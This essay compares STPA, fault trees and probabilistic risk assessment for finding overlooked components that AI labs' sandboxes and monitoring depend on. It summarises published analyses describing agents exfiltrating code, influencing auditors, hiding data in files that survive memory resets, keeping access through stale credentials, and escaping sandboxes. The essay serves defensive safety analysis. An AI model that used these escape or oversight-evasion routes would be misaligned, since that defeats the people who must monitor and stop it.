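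A system can also come to depend on an ordinary component after its design is finished. *Safe by design?* (2020), a post on the software reliability blog Surfing Complexity, attributes to Leveson the view that a system's design should contain the controls that eliminate or reduce its hazards. It contrasts this with resilience engineering, which pays more attention to how people keep imperfect systems working. On either view, a lab that analysed its stack once, from its design documents, would miss an exception that somebody added to the network rules a month later.

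*Hazard Analysis with STPA Methods* (Larit, Zennir and Rodriguez, 2025) examines how a steel plant in Algeria casts molten steel into billets. Unlike the hypothetical rocket, this plant is in operation. The steel runs freely into a mould, without the submerged nozzle that would steady its flow. A radioactive sensor measures the level of steel in the mould, and a controller adjusts it by changing how fast the machine withdraws the solidifying steel. If the level rises too high, molten steel can overflow.

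Larit and colleagues report "previously unrecognized risks" from inaccurate sensors, slow actuators and interventions by operators. In their example, a small actuator delay and a small sensor drift, each insignificant alone, can together make a command unsafe. However, the plant already treated the steel level as a danger and had an alarm for levels above 90% or below 30%. The study therefore found new ways for recognised safety equipment to cause harm. Larit and colleagues also write only that traditional methods "may overlook" such risks, which is weaker than showing that a traditional analysis of the same plant missed them.

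An analysis can also produce more findings than anyone can act on. *A Scalable Framework for the Management of STPA Requirements* (2025), a study of electric vertical-takeoff aircraft, reports that STPA can produce up to a few thousand requirements for a complex system such as helicopter operations. It describes a lack of frameworks for managing and ranking them, which matters most when development is fast. If a requirement for the package repository were in a list that long, the lab might not act on it, even though the analysis had identified the component.

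### STPA-Sec, the version for security

A model under test may actively look for a way out, whereas nobody was attacking Google's quota system or the Algerian steel plant. William Young and Nancy Leveson introduced STPA-Sec in *Systems Thinking for Safety and Security* (2013) to deal with deliberate attacks. Security analysts often start by listing the likely attackers and the ways they might get in. Young and Leveson start with the losses and ask what the system must keep under control, whatever the cause. STPA-Sec keeps STPA's four steps, but the analyst looks for hostile causes as well as accidental ones.

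An analyst who starts from known attacks will tend to study the components that attackers have used before, so starting from the losses instead should help find hidden control points.

The main published criticisms come from researchers who tried the method and then modified it. *Limitation and Improvement of STPA-Sec for Safety and Security Co-analysis* (Schmittner, Ma and Puschner, 2016) applies it to the battery management system of a hybrid vehicle, finds several limitations in the security extension, and proposes changes to improve how it identifies security scenarios. *STPA-SafeSec* (Friedberg and colleagues, 2017) works through an example from the power grid. It adds a second diagram that maps the abstract control loops onto the physical devices and network links that carry them, because an attacker's options depend on them.

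The fourth step of the original method already covers the path a command takes, so the devices and links should come up there if the analyst asks about them. With the second diagram, the analyst has to list them even if no scenario has involved them, which would make it harder to leave out a package repository.

Leaks are also difficult to analyze with STPA, because a control structure shows commands and feedback, and secret data can leave a system without changing either. The analyst can list a leak as a loss in the first step, as the STPA handbook allows, but then needs some way to find the routes by which the data could leave. Containment raises the same problem, since a model's traffic may leave a sandbox while every command and reading remains correct.

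Security engineers have begun to accept STPA. According to Carlucci and colleagues, the standards that refer to it include RTCA DO-356A, on aircraft security, and SAE J3307, published in 2025. These references show that specialists consider the method respectable, but they don't measure what it finds.

### Who reports the cases, and when

Most of the people who report STPA's successes develop, teach or use the method. Thomas co-wrote the account of Google's pilot. MIT PSAS's *Quality Control for Real-World STPA* (2026) describes him as a co-developer of STPA and the executive director of the MIT partnership that promotes it. *STPA Hazard Analysis Practice* (2026), a set of slides by Thomas, Klein and Holthaus, shows that he also taught it alongside Google's engineers. Leveson, who created STPA, co-wrote the rocket study. Other cases come from MIT students, such as Paquin, whose thesis, *A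 systems-based analysis method for safety design in rocket testing controllers*, covers the computers that run test firings of a NASA rocket.

The findings may still be true. The people who know a method best are usually the ones who write about it, and Google has commercial reasons to drop a method that wastes its engineers' time. According to MIT PSAS's *The intersection of STAMP/STPA and Chaos Engineering* (2026), Google Maps, Google Cloud and the self-driving car company Waymo all use STPA. Klein says he was once an "STPA hater", so the results have persuaded at least one sceptic. But an engineer who remained sceptical would be unlikely to give conference talks about STPA, and a team that spent five months on an analysis and found nothing would have little reason to publish it. The published record therefore probably makes STPA look more productive than it is.

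The totals are also hard to interpret. Falzone and Treynor Sloss report hundreds of scenarios, with each analysis taking some weeks of an engineer's work. *STPA for Software Workshop*, by Klein, Barroso and Holthaus, refers to work on dozens of critical internal systems. These numbers show that the method produces findings for a reasonable amount of work, but not whether it misses hidden components. To judge that, one would need to know how many later outages came from something an analysis had left out.

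Claims that STPA "would have prevented" an incident are prone to hindsight bias. Such a claim is true only if an analyst who knew nothing of the incident would have drawn the relevant part of the system and written down the scenario, and someone would then have chosen that scenario from a long list and fixed it properly. An analyst who already knows how the incident happened can easily trace it through the diagram, which makes the first two steps look more certain than they were. In Surfing Complexity's *The demon of the gaps*, the same blogger objects to using the share of past incidents a technique would have prevented as an estimate of its future effect, and proposes treating reliability work as something that improves the odds. On that view, the four incidents in Google's pilot suggest that STPA improved the company's odds, but they do not show by how much.

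A blind test would be more convincing. Analysts who did not know what had gone wrong would study a system as it stood before an incident, and someone else would compare their scenarios with what happened. Trials that compare STPA with fault tree analysis on the same system sometimes come closer to this than the case studies do. A lab could run a similar test on its own analyses by keeping a dated copy of each one and checking every later incident against it.

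## How fault trees treat the same question

Fault tree analysis, a much older method than STPA, starts from one unwanted event and works backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Bell Laboratories developed it in the early 1960s for the US Air Force's Minuteman missile, and Rising and Leveson call it the most widely used hazard analysis method in aerospace. Analysts looking for hidden control points can use a finished tree to find every component in it whose failure alone would cause the event.

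### Gates, basic events and cut sets

Suppose a chemical plant fills a tank with solvent through a pipe that has two shut-off valves, one behind the other. Both should close when the tank is full. Either valve can stop the flow, so the tank overflows only if both stay open.

The analyst writes "tank overflows" at the top of the page as the top event. She then asks what would have to happen for it to occur, and connects the answers to it with a gate. An AND gate means that all the events below it must occur to cause the event above, while an OR gate means that any one of them is enough. She breaks down each event in the same way until she reaches basic events, which she doesn't break down further, often because the plant has records of how frequently they happen. In the simplest tree for the tank, an AND gate joins two basic events, "valve 1 sticks open" and "valve 2 sticks open".

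A cut set is a group of basic events that would together cause the top event, here the overflow. It is minimal if removing any one of those events would prevent the overflow. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, describe finding the minimal cut sets as the last step of the analysis. The simplest tree has only one minimal cut set, which contains both valves.

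If each valve sticks on one filling in a hundred, and neither affects the other, the analyst multiplies the two probabilities. The probability that the tank overflows is then 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or once in 10,000 fillings.

Now suppose that the valves need compressed air to close, that both get it from the same compressor, and that the compressor is off during one filling in a thousand. Each valve can now stay open for either of two reasons, so the analyst adds an OR gate under each. Let A and B stand for the two valves sticking, and C for the compressor being off. With AND written as multiplication and OR as addition, the tree becomes:

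(A + C)(B + C) = AB + AC + BC + C = AB + C

The terms AC and BC drop out because C alone is enough. The tree therefore has two minimal cut sets, one with both valves and one with only the compressor. The probability of an overflow is 0.001 + (0.999 × 0.0001), or about 0.0011, eleven times the earlier figure. An analyst who calculated a total for each valve and multiplied the two would get about 0.00012, because she would be treating the shared compressor as two independent ones.

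| Tree | Minimal cut sets | Probability of overflow per filling |
|---|---|---|
| Two valves, air supply left out | Both valves | 0.0001 |
| Two valves, one compressor | Both valves; the compressor | about 0.0011 |
| Three valves, one compressor | All three valves; the compressor | about 0.0010 |
| Two valves, two independent compressors that can each supply both | Both valves; both compressors | about 0.0001 |

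### Common-cause failure

In a common-cause failure, one event disables several components that are meant to back each other up. In the tank example, adding a second compressor removes most of the risk, while adding a third valve hardly helps because it needs the same air supply as the other two.

Safety engineers have long had procedures for this problem. ARP 4761, the aviation industry's recommended practice for assessing aircraft system safety, includes a common cause analysis alongside its fault trees. STPA's developers claim that their method addresses the problem too. Thomas (2021), in *Investigation of the Use of System-Theoretic Process Analysis at the NRC*, says that STPA addresses common causes that can defeat diversity, the practice of using different kinds of equipment so that they don't all fail in the same way.

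A shared cause can also be organizational, such as pressure to save money. The pesticide plant at Bhopal, in India, had many layers of protection before its gas leak in 1984. Leveson writes that poor maintenance procedures, flawed design and economic pressure undermined them, and that some, including the refrigeration, had been turned off. A fault tree that gave each layer its own small, independent probability of failure would have made the plant look very safe. Like the compressor, the pressure to save money would have belonged under several branches of the tree, but it is much harder to recognize as a basic event and even harder to assign a probability.

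### A precise answer about the components in the tree

A minimal cut set containing a single event is a clear warning that the failure of one component is enough to cause the top event. STPA has no equivalent output. An STPA of the tank might well include two loss scenarios in which a valve receives no air, but the analyst would have to notice that both involve the same compressor. In a fault tree, the algebra identifies the shared compressor, even if the tree is too large to check by eye.

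Larger cut sets are useful too. The nursery's hedge, with a deep ditch behind it, would appear in a cut set of two events.

However, the algebra can combine only the events that the analyst has written down. If she leaves out the air supply, she gets 0.0001, the answer in the first row of the table, and cannot tell from the calculation that it is wrong by a factor of eleven. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner describe the inputs to a fault tree as a description of the design and a known hazard, failure or accident. An analyst working from such a description is most likely to leave out a component that nobody associates with safety.

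Rising and Leveson make a similar objection. They write that fault tree analysis assumes the tree is complete, although a launch vehicle has hundreds of thousands of components and the tree becomes cumbersome to update as the design changes. They add that analysts often assume components fail independently, and that a component in a tree has either failed or not, which neglects partial failures and timing. They also write that analysts usually leave software out because it does not wear out or fail at random.

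Some of these criticisms are about how people use fault trees. The compressor example shows that a tree can represent a dependence once the analyst knows about it. The objection about completeness is more fundamental, and it applies equally to STPA. Leaving the package repository out of a control structure is the same mistake as leaving it out of a fault tree, though the fault tree analyst may be more confident in her result because it includes a probability.

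### Comparisons on the same system

If both methods have this weakness, the important question is which one makes analysts more likely to include a component they had overlooked. Several teams have applied STPA to systems that engineers had already analysed with older methods.

The best-known comparison uses an aircraft wheel brake system, a worked example in ARP 4761. Fleming, Thomas and Leveson (2015) applied STPA to that example in *A Comparison of SAE ARP 4761 and STPA Safety Assessment Processes*. According to the summary of MIT's work on the brakes in *A New Approach to Hazard Analysis for Rotorcraft* (Abrecht, Arterburn and colleagues, 2016), the ARP 4761 process led mainly to numerical requirements. It assumed pilots would correct failures, without considering their own errors, and left software out of the failure calculations. The STPA analysis covered both pilots and software. These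 findings show differences in the kinds of danger each method considers, but they don't show how many dangers an analyst would miss with either.

Abrecht and colleagues applied STPA to the warnings for the electrical and flight control systems on a version of the Black Hawk helicopter. They compared the results with a safety assessment that others had done independently using traditional methods. The STPA analysis included every hazard in that assessment that concerned those two systems, and many more.

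One example is the small auxiliary engine that powers rotor-blade de-icing when a main generator is lost. The earlier assessment listed chafing as a fault that could stop this engine from starting. The STPA team asked why the crew might fail to switch on the engine's generator even when the generator worked. One possibility was that the crew had acknowledged the warning about the main generator before there was any ice, and did not think of the extra power when they later needed it. A list of broken parts would not contain this useful finding. But Abrecht and colleagues concede that a "one-to-one comparison of all results is not possible", because the two analyses differed in focus.

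A Japanese cargo spacecraft allows a more direct comparison, because engineers had used fault trees to certify it. Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017) report in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* that an STPA of the spacecraft identified all the causes in the earlier analysis, as well as others in software, system design and the integration of parts. They also note that STPA's developers had often been the ones comparing it with older methods, which was a reason to run their own study.

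Koivisto, who had no part in developing STPA, reached a less enthusiastic conclusion in *Application of STPA in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2025). Koivisto analysed the backup cooling for the spent fuel pool at the Loviisa nuclear plant in Finland. The plant already had a fault tree for this system. Engineers had filled it in partly by failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which examines each component in turn for how it could fail and what would follow. The FMEA had identified 40 failure modes for 27 components, and a separate study of human reliability had added four operator errors.

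The STPA covered all 44. It also explained operator errors better. The existing model had a single probability that an operator "fails to recognize the need" for the backup system or fails to operate it, while the STPA scenarios described how these failures could happen. For instance, an operator might connect the pump to an emergency tank that was already empty because they received a wrong instruction or misunderstood the situation. Even so, Koivisto judged that STPA offered little benefit for the extra time it took.

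Both conclusions may be right for the systems concerned. The Loviisa system has hand-operated valves, a manually started pump and no automated control, so it has little of the software that STPA's developers mainly had in mind. A lab's computing stack is almost entirely software, so in that respect it is closer to the helicopter. Koivisto also reports that nuclear experts liked the control diagram best, because it combined many documents in one figure that people from different disciplines could discuss. That might be very useful at a lab, where the engineer who knows what the package repository can reach may never have spoken to the person who designs the safety tests.

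### Why a longer list is not proof of a better method

Two studies produced counts, but neither count measures what a lab would want to know. One appears to favour STPA, and the other appears to show no difference.

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner ran an experiment with 21 students at the University of Stuttgart. They divided the students into three groups of seven and trained them in fault trees, FMEA and STPA. Each group used each method once, on a different system each time. The systems were train doors, a car's anti-lock brakes, and the equipment that warns pilots of other aircraft. The groups had two hours per analysis to write software safety requirements.

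| Average per analysis | Fault trees | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all requirements reported | 23% | 33% | 44% |
| Share of the types of requirement | 40% | 63% | 70% |
| Time taken | 88 minutes | 94 minutes | 116 minutes |

The groups that used STPA reported nearly twice as many requirements as those that used fault trees and took about a third longer. The differences were statistically significant, but the average for each method comes from only three lists, one joint list per group.

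Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the first row "recall", which normally means the share of everything there was to find. They divided each method's count by the total from all the methods, because nobody knew how many requirements there were to find. The three averages add up to exactly 100%, which suggests that a requirement reported by two groups counted twice in the total. If so, the figure is each method's share of the output, and it can't be used to tell whether the students who used fault trees found something important that the others missed. The second row may favour the method that Leveson built around her scheme of control flaws, because part of the classification of types came from that scheme.

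Sulaman and colleagues examined the overlap between the hazards that STPA and FMEA found in a car's collision avoidance system, which warns the driver and then brakes if the driver does nothing. One researcher had already analysed the system with STPA and found 22 hazards. A second, who had not seen those results, used FMEA and found 21. The comparison does not include a fault tree, but it is the only one of these studies that matches the two lists item by item.

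They report an overlap of 13 hazards out of 30 distinct ones. In their table, those 13 FMEA entries correspond to only 11 in the STPA, because two of the STPA's hazards were broad enough to cover two FMEA entries each. Another 11 hazards appear only in the STPA, and 8 only in the FMEA. The count therefore depends on how finely the analyst divides hazards. Koivisto noticed the same at Loviisa, where the number of loss scenarios depended greatly on how willing the analyst was to merge similar causes.

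Eight hazards were missing from the STPA, including poor performance by the operating system, which all three parts of the collision avoidance system share, and an attacker who pretends to be a measuring device. The operating system, like a package repository, is an ordinary component that everything else relies on. The analyst who went through the system part by part recorded the operating system hazard, but the STPA's control diagram showed controllers, sensors and brakes and left out the software they all ran on.

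This is weak evidence because only one analyst used each method. The FMEA analyst had twenty years' experience in industry, while the other had five years in research, and the FMEA analyst might have thought of the operating system with any method. Carlucci and colleagues say of STPA and similar methods that different analysts working from the same sources would plausibly identify different sets of hazards. A fair test would therefore need several analysts for each method. Still, the case shows how an inventory of components can reveal something that a diagram of commands and feedback leaves out.

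A long list may also contain many hazards that don't matter. Sulaman and colleagues sensibly define an effective method as one that identifies many relevant hazards and few irrelevant ones, but a simple count doesn't show how many are relevant. For a lab, a list of three hundred scenarios that omitted the package repository would be worse than a list of ten that included it.

A blind test on a past accident would avoid these problems. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for the American electricity industry, organised one. *Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis*, a set of slides on STPA, describes it as a "blind study to test multiple methods" on a system that injects coolant into a reactor, to see which could identify the accident. This design judges a method by whether it finds a known accident rather than by the length of its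 list. However, one accident is a small sample, and it can't show how a method would do on a different kind of system.

EPRI also concluded from its research on digital control systems that no single method could deal with all their hazards. Sandia National Laboratories then developed a process that combines STPA with fault trees. The combination makes sense because STPA prompts analysts to consider software and human decisions that they might otherwise leave out of a tree, and the tree shows which of the resulting events would be enough to cause an accident. Analysts using both methods could still overlook the compressor.

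### Fault trees and probabilistic risk assessment for AI

None of these comparisons involved an AI lab, and researchers who have chosen STPA for AI have justified the choice mainly by argument. Barrett and colleagues say that they did not compare STPA with other methods, and that no hazard analysis technique is guaranteed to find every hazard.

Carlucci and colleagues considered fault trees but set them aside for two reasons. Fault trees trace a bad outcome to the failure of individual parts, so they miss hazards that arise when working parts interact. They also assume an identifiable triggering event. Carlucci and colleagues were studying loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably check, reverse or stop what AI systems do inside a company, and this may happen so gradually that there is no such event.

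They also rejected quantitative risk modelling, in which an analyst divides a scenario into steps, gives each step a probability and combines them. They write that this has worked for the misuse of AI in cyberattacks because security researchers have a standard catalogue of the steps attackers take and decades of evidence on how often they succeed. Loss of control has no such catalogue, no catastrophe has yet occurred from which to estimate a rate, and tests of models' tendency to misbehave remain immature.

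These reasons are weaker for containment. A containment breach usually has an identifiable moment, such as the first connection from a sandbox to the internet, which an analyst could use as a top event. Minimal cut sets don't require probabilities, so she could identify which components containment depends on without knowing how often they fail.

A fault tree can also include events other than broken parts. The Loviisa tree included operators' mistakes, and nuclear engineers have worked out how to treat mistakes that depend on each other. To keep a large tree manageable, they discard cut sets with very low probabilities. If they treat two errors by the same crew as independent, they may discard the combination as too improbable, although a crew that has misread the situation once is likely to keep misreading it. In *Human Reliability Dependency Analysis and Model Integration Process*, Grobbelaar,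 Hirt and colleagues therefore set the probabilities of human errors high before solving the tree, so that these combinations are kept for someone to examine. Fault trees also have a symbol, the house event, for something that is expected to happen in normal operation. An analyst could use it for a server that forwards requests as its designers intended.

A fault tree could represent most of what Carlucci and colleagues say it misses, provided the analyst already had the interaction in mind. Their objection is better understood as being about what fault tree analysis encourages people to look for. STPA requires the analyst to ask how a correct command could be dangerous in some context. Someone building a fault tree can ask that too, but the procedure doesn't require it.

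Estimating the probabilities is a greater difficulty. The chance that a model under test gets past a barrier depends on its skill and persistence, so an estimate made for one model may be badly wrong for another. Two barriers that require the same skill are also not independent, since a model that can defeat one can probably defeat the other. Even a 0.0001 chance of escape per run would give about a 63% chance of at least one escape in 10,000 independent runs.

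Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum nevertheless applied fault trees to AI in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe for Risk and Decision Analysis* (2017). Their top event is a global catastrophe caused by an AI that has become far more intelligent than people by repeatedly improving itself. The tree sets out conditions that would have to hold for this to happen, both in the AI and in how people develop and manage it, and the model adds measures that might reduce the risk. People can use it to see which of those conditions they disagree about. At that scale, however, containment is a single barrier between an AI and the world, and the literature Barrett and Baum drew on gave them no reason to divide it into servers, credentials and network rules. An analyst at a lab would have to add that detail.

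Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues start from the AI system in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025). Probabilistic risk assessment, which is standard in the nuclear industry, estimates how likely different accidents are and how much harm they would do. The paper's version guides assessors through a list of a system's aspects, including its capabilities, its knowledge and its affordances (what its surroundings allow it to do). The assessors then trace paths from these aspects to harm in society. They estimate likelihood and severity in broad bands, which is reasonable given the lack of data, and record their evidence and assumptions.

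Containment fits into this framework most naturally through the affordances, because what a model can do depends on what its sandbox can reach. A package repository connected to the internet would be one such affordance. But the assessors, like an STPA analyst, would have to know about that connection before they could list it.

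## Published STPA analyses of AI labs and their systems

Outside researchers produced the published STPA analyses of AI labs, working mainly from public documents. They identified plausible weaknesses in how labs supervise their models, especially in who has the authority to act and how quickly those people can act. They examined the servers and network rules that implement a sandbox in much less detail.

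### What the analyses model

*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applied STPA to three kinds of AI product: a Dutch program that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies, a Canadian system that chooses insulin doses, and tools that turn text into images for video storyboards. The study produced nine control diagrams, three for each case, and found that STPA's four steps needed only a few adaptations. Missing feedback between teams came up as a cause in all three cases. For example, a team that builds a model often uses a dataset that another team collected earlier, and the two have no regular way to tell each other about problems. The engineers who run a lab's sandboxes and those who run its package repository could be in the same position, though the study did not cover that kind of infrastructure.

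STAMP also influenced early work at the British government's AI Security Institute. The essay *Engineering a Safer World*, named after a book by Leveson, is by a researcher who modelled loss-of-control risks there in 2024. The team started from Leveson's generic diagram of how companies and governments keep a technology safe. The essay's version for AI has only a handful of boxes, including an agent, its user, the developer's research and monitoring, company leadership and society. The author admits to "sweeping huge amounts of detail under the rug". According to the essay, AI is awkward to diagram this way because a capable agent can act on any level of the hierarchy that is supposed to control it, so the analyst has to think about security as well as safety.

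Mylius analysed an agent that helps an AI company's researchers by running experiments on sensitive code. The agent can read and write files in a code repository and browse the web, and nobody knows whether it is trustworthy. He took this scenario from an existing sketch of a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. He drew the system boundary around the company and listed 14 entities, all inside it except the internet. They include the agent, its users, automated monitors, a human auditor, the file repository and a "scaffold layer", the software that passes tasks and data between the other entities. He pursued one of 18 listed hazards, that the agent sends sensitive data to outsiders, and developed four unsafe control actions in detail.

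None of the 14 entities is a firewall, a web proxy or a package server. The agent may use the internet "under certain constraints". Mylius writes that a model of a real deployment would add measures such as sandboxing and layered security. Leaving these measures out is reasonable in a demonstration, but someone with access to a real lab would still have to work out what enforces those constraints.

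Barrett and colleagues compiled a table of prompts for analysts looking for the causes of an unsafe control action, but did not model a lab. Each prompt links a characteristic of AI, such as deception or acting faster than people can, to a way control might fail. The prompts cover one simple loop, in which people supervise a deployed system that contains an AI. They tried the prompts on an imaginary intelligence agency that uses an AI agent to look for bomb threats in chat messages. In one scenario, the supervisors decide to change what the agent looks for, but approvals and testing delay the update, and the agent misses threats in the meantime.

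Barrett and colleagues leave out the design and development phases, interactions between several AI agents, and the managers and regulators above the supervisors. The first omission matters most for containment, because labs run their least restricted tests on models still in development. They also leave open whether the framework would apply to an AI far more capable than people.

Carlucci and colleagues published the largest of these studies in June 2026, a month before OpenAI's models reached the internet through a package repository. They modelled a coding agent inside a generic lab, drew the system boundary around the whole company, and applied two other methods alongside STPA. Analysts use Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) to look for gaps in a written description of how an organisation intends to control something. They use the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM)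 to look for ways ordinary variation in people's work can add up to a dangerous result.

| Analysis | System modelled | Size | Compute, network and tooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rismani and colleagues | Three AI products, from data collection to use | Nine control diagrams | Parts of the products only |
| Mylius | Research agent inside an AI company | 14 entities, 18 hazards, four unsafe control actions developed | File repository and scaffold layer included; sandboxing left for a fuller model |
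| Barrett and colleagues | Any system in operation that contains an AI | One control loop | Networks mentioned as a source of delay and error |
| Carlucci and colleagues, STECA | Governance of a generic lab | 15 controllers, 21 control relationships, about 50 findings | Sandboxing and three other mechanisms listed as controllers |
| Carlucci and colleagues, STPA | Coding agent that edits the lab's codebase | Three controllers, eight hazards, seven control actions | Absorbed into broader control loops |
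| Carlucci and colleagues, FRAM | Everyday work with the same agent | Six functions | Treated as a stable background |

### Authority, feedback and delay

The most convincing findings are about people and procedures. In one of Mylius's scenarios, the safeguards team detects that the agent is trying to send code out of the company but delays shutting it down, and the code gets out. The team delays because it is under pressure to finish important research and believes that closer monitoring will be enough. Security staff lack the authority to overrule the research leadership.

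In another scenario, the scaffold layer commands a reset of the agent's memory between tasks, but a software bug makes the reset fail. The scaffold layer continues as if the reset had succeeded, because no feedback confirms that the memory is empty. Fixing the bug would not be enough, since resets that failed for other reasons would still go undetected.

In the remaining two scenarios, an agent gets around oversight, either by influencing the auditor or by keeping information in ordinary files that survive a reset. Isolation between tasks can therefore depend on a component as ordinary as a file store. Mylius included the file store in his diagram from the start because the scenario has the agent read and write files there through the scaffold layer. He could more easily have overlooked a server that the scenario did not mention.

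In his talk *STPA & AI Control* (2025), Mylius presents STPA as a way for a company to be confident that its safety case covers everything important. His example cannot show whether STPA achieves this. He claims less in his paper, where he notes that other systematic methods might find the same causes and that the safety case he was checking was never meant to be exhaustive. He proposes a pilot in which one or two people at a lab would analyse a single threat, interview the staff who know the system, and compare the results with the risks the lab had already identified. This would be a much better test. Mylius also says that an analyst who concentrates on one kind of loss still needs a detailed control structure, because the analysis narrows only in the third step. A lab that followed this advice would be less likely to miss an ordinary server than one that usually stopped after a fifth of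 the analysis, as Google's teams did.

The STPA by Carlucci and colleagues has a much simpler diagram, which shows a safety and security team, a software engineer, the coding agent and the codebase that the agent edits. The control actions include stopping the agent, changing its permissions and running commands on a computer. They checked each action against STPA's four categories and listed 22 unsafe control actions.

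Carlucci and colleagues discuss at length a case in which the safety team stops the agent only after it has produced something harmful. The staff may have recognised the danger but received approval too late, or the warning may have been waiting in a queue. In the monitoring arrangements they describe, a person looks at a flagged case about 30 minutes after the interaction ends. An agent that ran one command every ten seconds would run 180 commands in that time, and other automated systems might already be using its output. Stopping the agent would then be the right decision, and the stop command would work, but it would not undo the damage. Carlucci and colleagues therefore add a constraint that the system must detect when an agent is outpacing its overseers, then slow it down or hold back its output until they catch up.

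Some of their scenarios involve ordinary infrastructure, which has no box in the diagram. In one, an engineer removes a permission, but the agent keeps its access through a stored credential that dates from before the change. In another, the infrastructure moves a running agent to a new location, and the order to stop it goes to the old one. As in Google's quota case, STPA's later steps brought back details that the simple diagram leaves out. But both scenarios start from a command that somebody gave, and a route out of a sandbox may not involve one.

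Carlucci and colleagues had a language model generate the roughly 250 scenarios, which they report were "independently verified". The scenarios were too specific to describe one by one, so a second instance of the model sorted them into broader types, and the published table lists 35 of these types. Carlucci and colleagues warn that a language model's help can skew which scenarios people consider, and they call the results candidates, not a complete list. Mylius is more hopeful about such automation because STPA divides the work into small tasks that people can check, though he cites researchers who consider the automation experimental.

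For a lab looking for hidden control points, sorting scenarios into categories may be a bigger problem than generating them. A scenario about a particular server and one about a network switch could both be filed under "Infrastructure / API Failure". The lab would then know that infrastructure can fail, but not which server or switch to examine.

### Safeguards whose rules have no named owner

STECA starts from a concept of operations, a document that describes who controls a system, what they may do and what feedback they receive. AI labs do not publish one, so Carlucci and colleagues wrote one for their generic lab. They used the labs' safety frameworks, risk reports and other documents, and two laws, California's SB 53 on frontier AI and the European Union's AI Act.

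They then turned this description into a table of 21 control relationships. Each row names a controller, its control action, the process it acts on and the feedback it receives. Where the sources named no controller or no feedback, they entered "absent" instead of guessing, except for practices so universal in the industry that a document might not mention them. This produced about 50 findings about whether the described arrangements were complete and consistent. In a second pass, they compared the requirements with outside evidence, such as research and whistleblowers' accounts, and marked each as evidenced, violated or unknown.

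In the row for sandboxing, the controller is the sandbox mechanism. Its control action is to provide an environment with restricted network access and limited tools, where the riskier actions are impossible. The feedback is a record of what the agent tried to do, which the table marks as "implicit" because the public documents only imply that it exists. The row does not identify who decides what the sandbox may connect to.

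The same gap affects all four of the infrastructure mechanisms in the model:

- access control, which decides who can reach sensitive resources
- command allowlisting, which lets an agent run only commands of approved kinds
- automated invariant tests, which flag code changes that would alter properties important to security, such as limits on bandwidth
- sandboxing

The public documents describe what each mechanism enforces but do not name anyone who writes its policy and keeps it up to date. Code reviewers would not fill this gap, because they look at changes one at a time. Suppose a sandbox is allowed to contact five outside addresses, and engineers add one more each month, always for a good reason. After a year it is allowed to contact 17, although nobody decided that access to all 17 was safe.

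Of all the published findings, this one comes closest to the problem of hidden control points. A sandbox is a recognised safeguard, but the list of addresses it may contact can become an ordinary configuration file that nobody maintains for safety. A lab could likewise ask who decides what its package repository may fetch, and who finds out when that changes. But STECA prompts those questions only about components that appear in the documents, and labs' safety documents mostly cover what the labs already regard as safeguards.

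Carlucci and colleagues found similar gaps in governance. They could not tell from their sources who maintains the policy on what a deployed model may access, who assesses catastrophic risk from a lab's internal use of AI, who can pause or restrict a model when confidence in it drops, or who reports incidents to the regulator. SB 53 requires the risk assessment and the incident reports, so outsiders might expect to be able to check who is responsible for them.

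They also report that the documents name an official who can expand a model's deployment, by allowing internal use before a full audit, but nobody who can reduce it. This seems overstated, because in their own table the same official makes decisions that "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment. The clearer gap is that nobody in particular has the power to pause a model already in use.

These are gaps in the public record, as Carlucci and colleagues point out, and a lab may well have owners for all these policies without saying so. The analysis also covers only part of a lab's work: agents in ordinary coding, in long autonomous tasks, and in research where several agents work in parallel. According to the written concept, labs also use sandboxes for reinforcement learning and evaluations, and those sandboxes do not get general access to the computing cluster. But the model's nine processes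 include neither training nor testing, although testing is where containment is under the most strain.

### Infrastructure as a stable background

FRAM represents a system as a set of activities, called functions, whose results vary from day to day. The analyst asks what would happen if several functions performed at the poorer end of their acceptable range at the same time. Carlucci and colleagues put four functions in the foreground: an engineer uses the agent to develop software, the agent writes and runs code, reviewers and automated tests determine whether it is accepted, and monitors watch the agent. In the background, platform engineers provide computing infrastructure, and the safety team and company leaders set policies.

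The most useful result is that safeguards meant to back each other up can weaken at the same time. Over several months, staff grant more exceptions to permissions, delete monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and leave review requirements unchanged while the amount of code grows. Each decision is sensible at the time, but they all respond to the same pressures, such as the need to work faster and fatigue from false alarms. This is a slow form of the common-cause failure that fault tree analysts look for.

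A second pattern occurs suddenly, when a lab upgrades its model overnight but the monitors are still tuned to the old one. The other two patterns concern code review. In one, code written by the agent gradually becomes the standard by which people judge its later work. In the other, a reviewer who reads the agent's explanation of a change may look for evidence that the explanation is right instead of judging the code independently.

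To study how policies drift, Carlucci and colleagues moved policy-setting from the background to the foreground. They left infrastructure in the background because they assumed it stays stable during a single coding task. That is reasonable for a task that takes an hour, but over a year engineers replace servers, issue new credentials and change network routes. The model's infrastructure function supplies the agent's network access, so it would include a package repository. With that function in the background, the analysis could not show the repository's behaviour changing. An analyst with access to a lab could run FRAM again with infrastructure in the foreground.

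Carlucci and colleagues also describe two patterns that they discarded. One was data leaving the lab through the side effects of other activity, which they judged unrealistic given the lab's baseline controls. The other was the gradual degradation of the infrastructure that controls depend on, which they dropped because it "reduced to standard software quality management".

Both decisions are open to question. The first relies on controls whose effectiveness outsiders cannot verify, and the baseline includes documented cases of models circumventing sandboxes. The second matters more, because an analyst who excludes routine maintenance will probably also exclude the hidden control points. Still, Carlucci and colleagues had decided to include ordinary quality and security problems only where these could plausibly contribute to a loss of control, and without that limit the study could have grown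 to cover almost everything a software company does. But an analyst cannot judge whether a decaying server could contribute to a loss of control without first finding out what depends on it.

Barrett and colleagues note that commands to an AI system, and feedback from it, will probably travel through routers and other network equipment, where delays, limited bandwidth and transmission errors could cause problems. For containment, an analyst would also need to treat the network as a boundary and ask where else the AI's traffic could go. Barrett and colleagues also recommend regular audits and a formal procedure for assessing changes, because controls tend to degrade unnoticed. A lab could apply both to its package repository.

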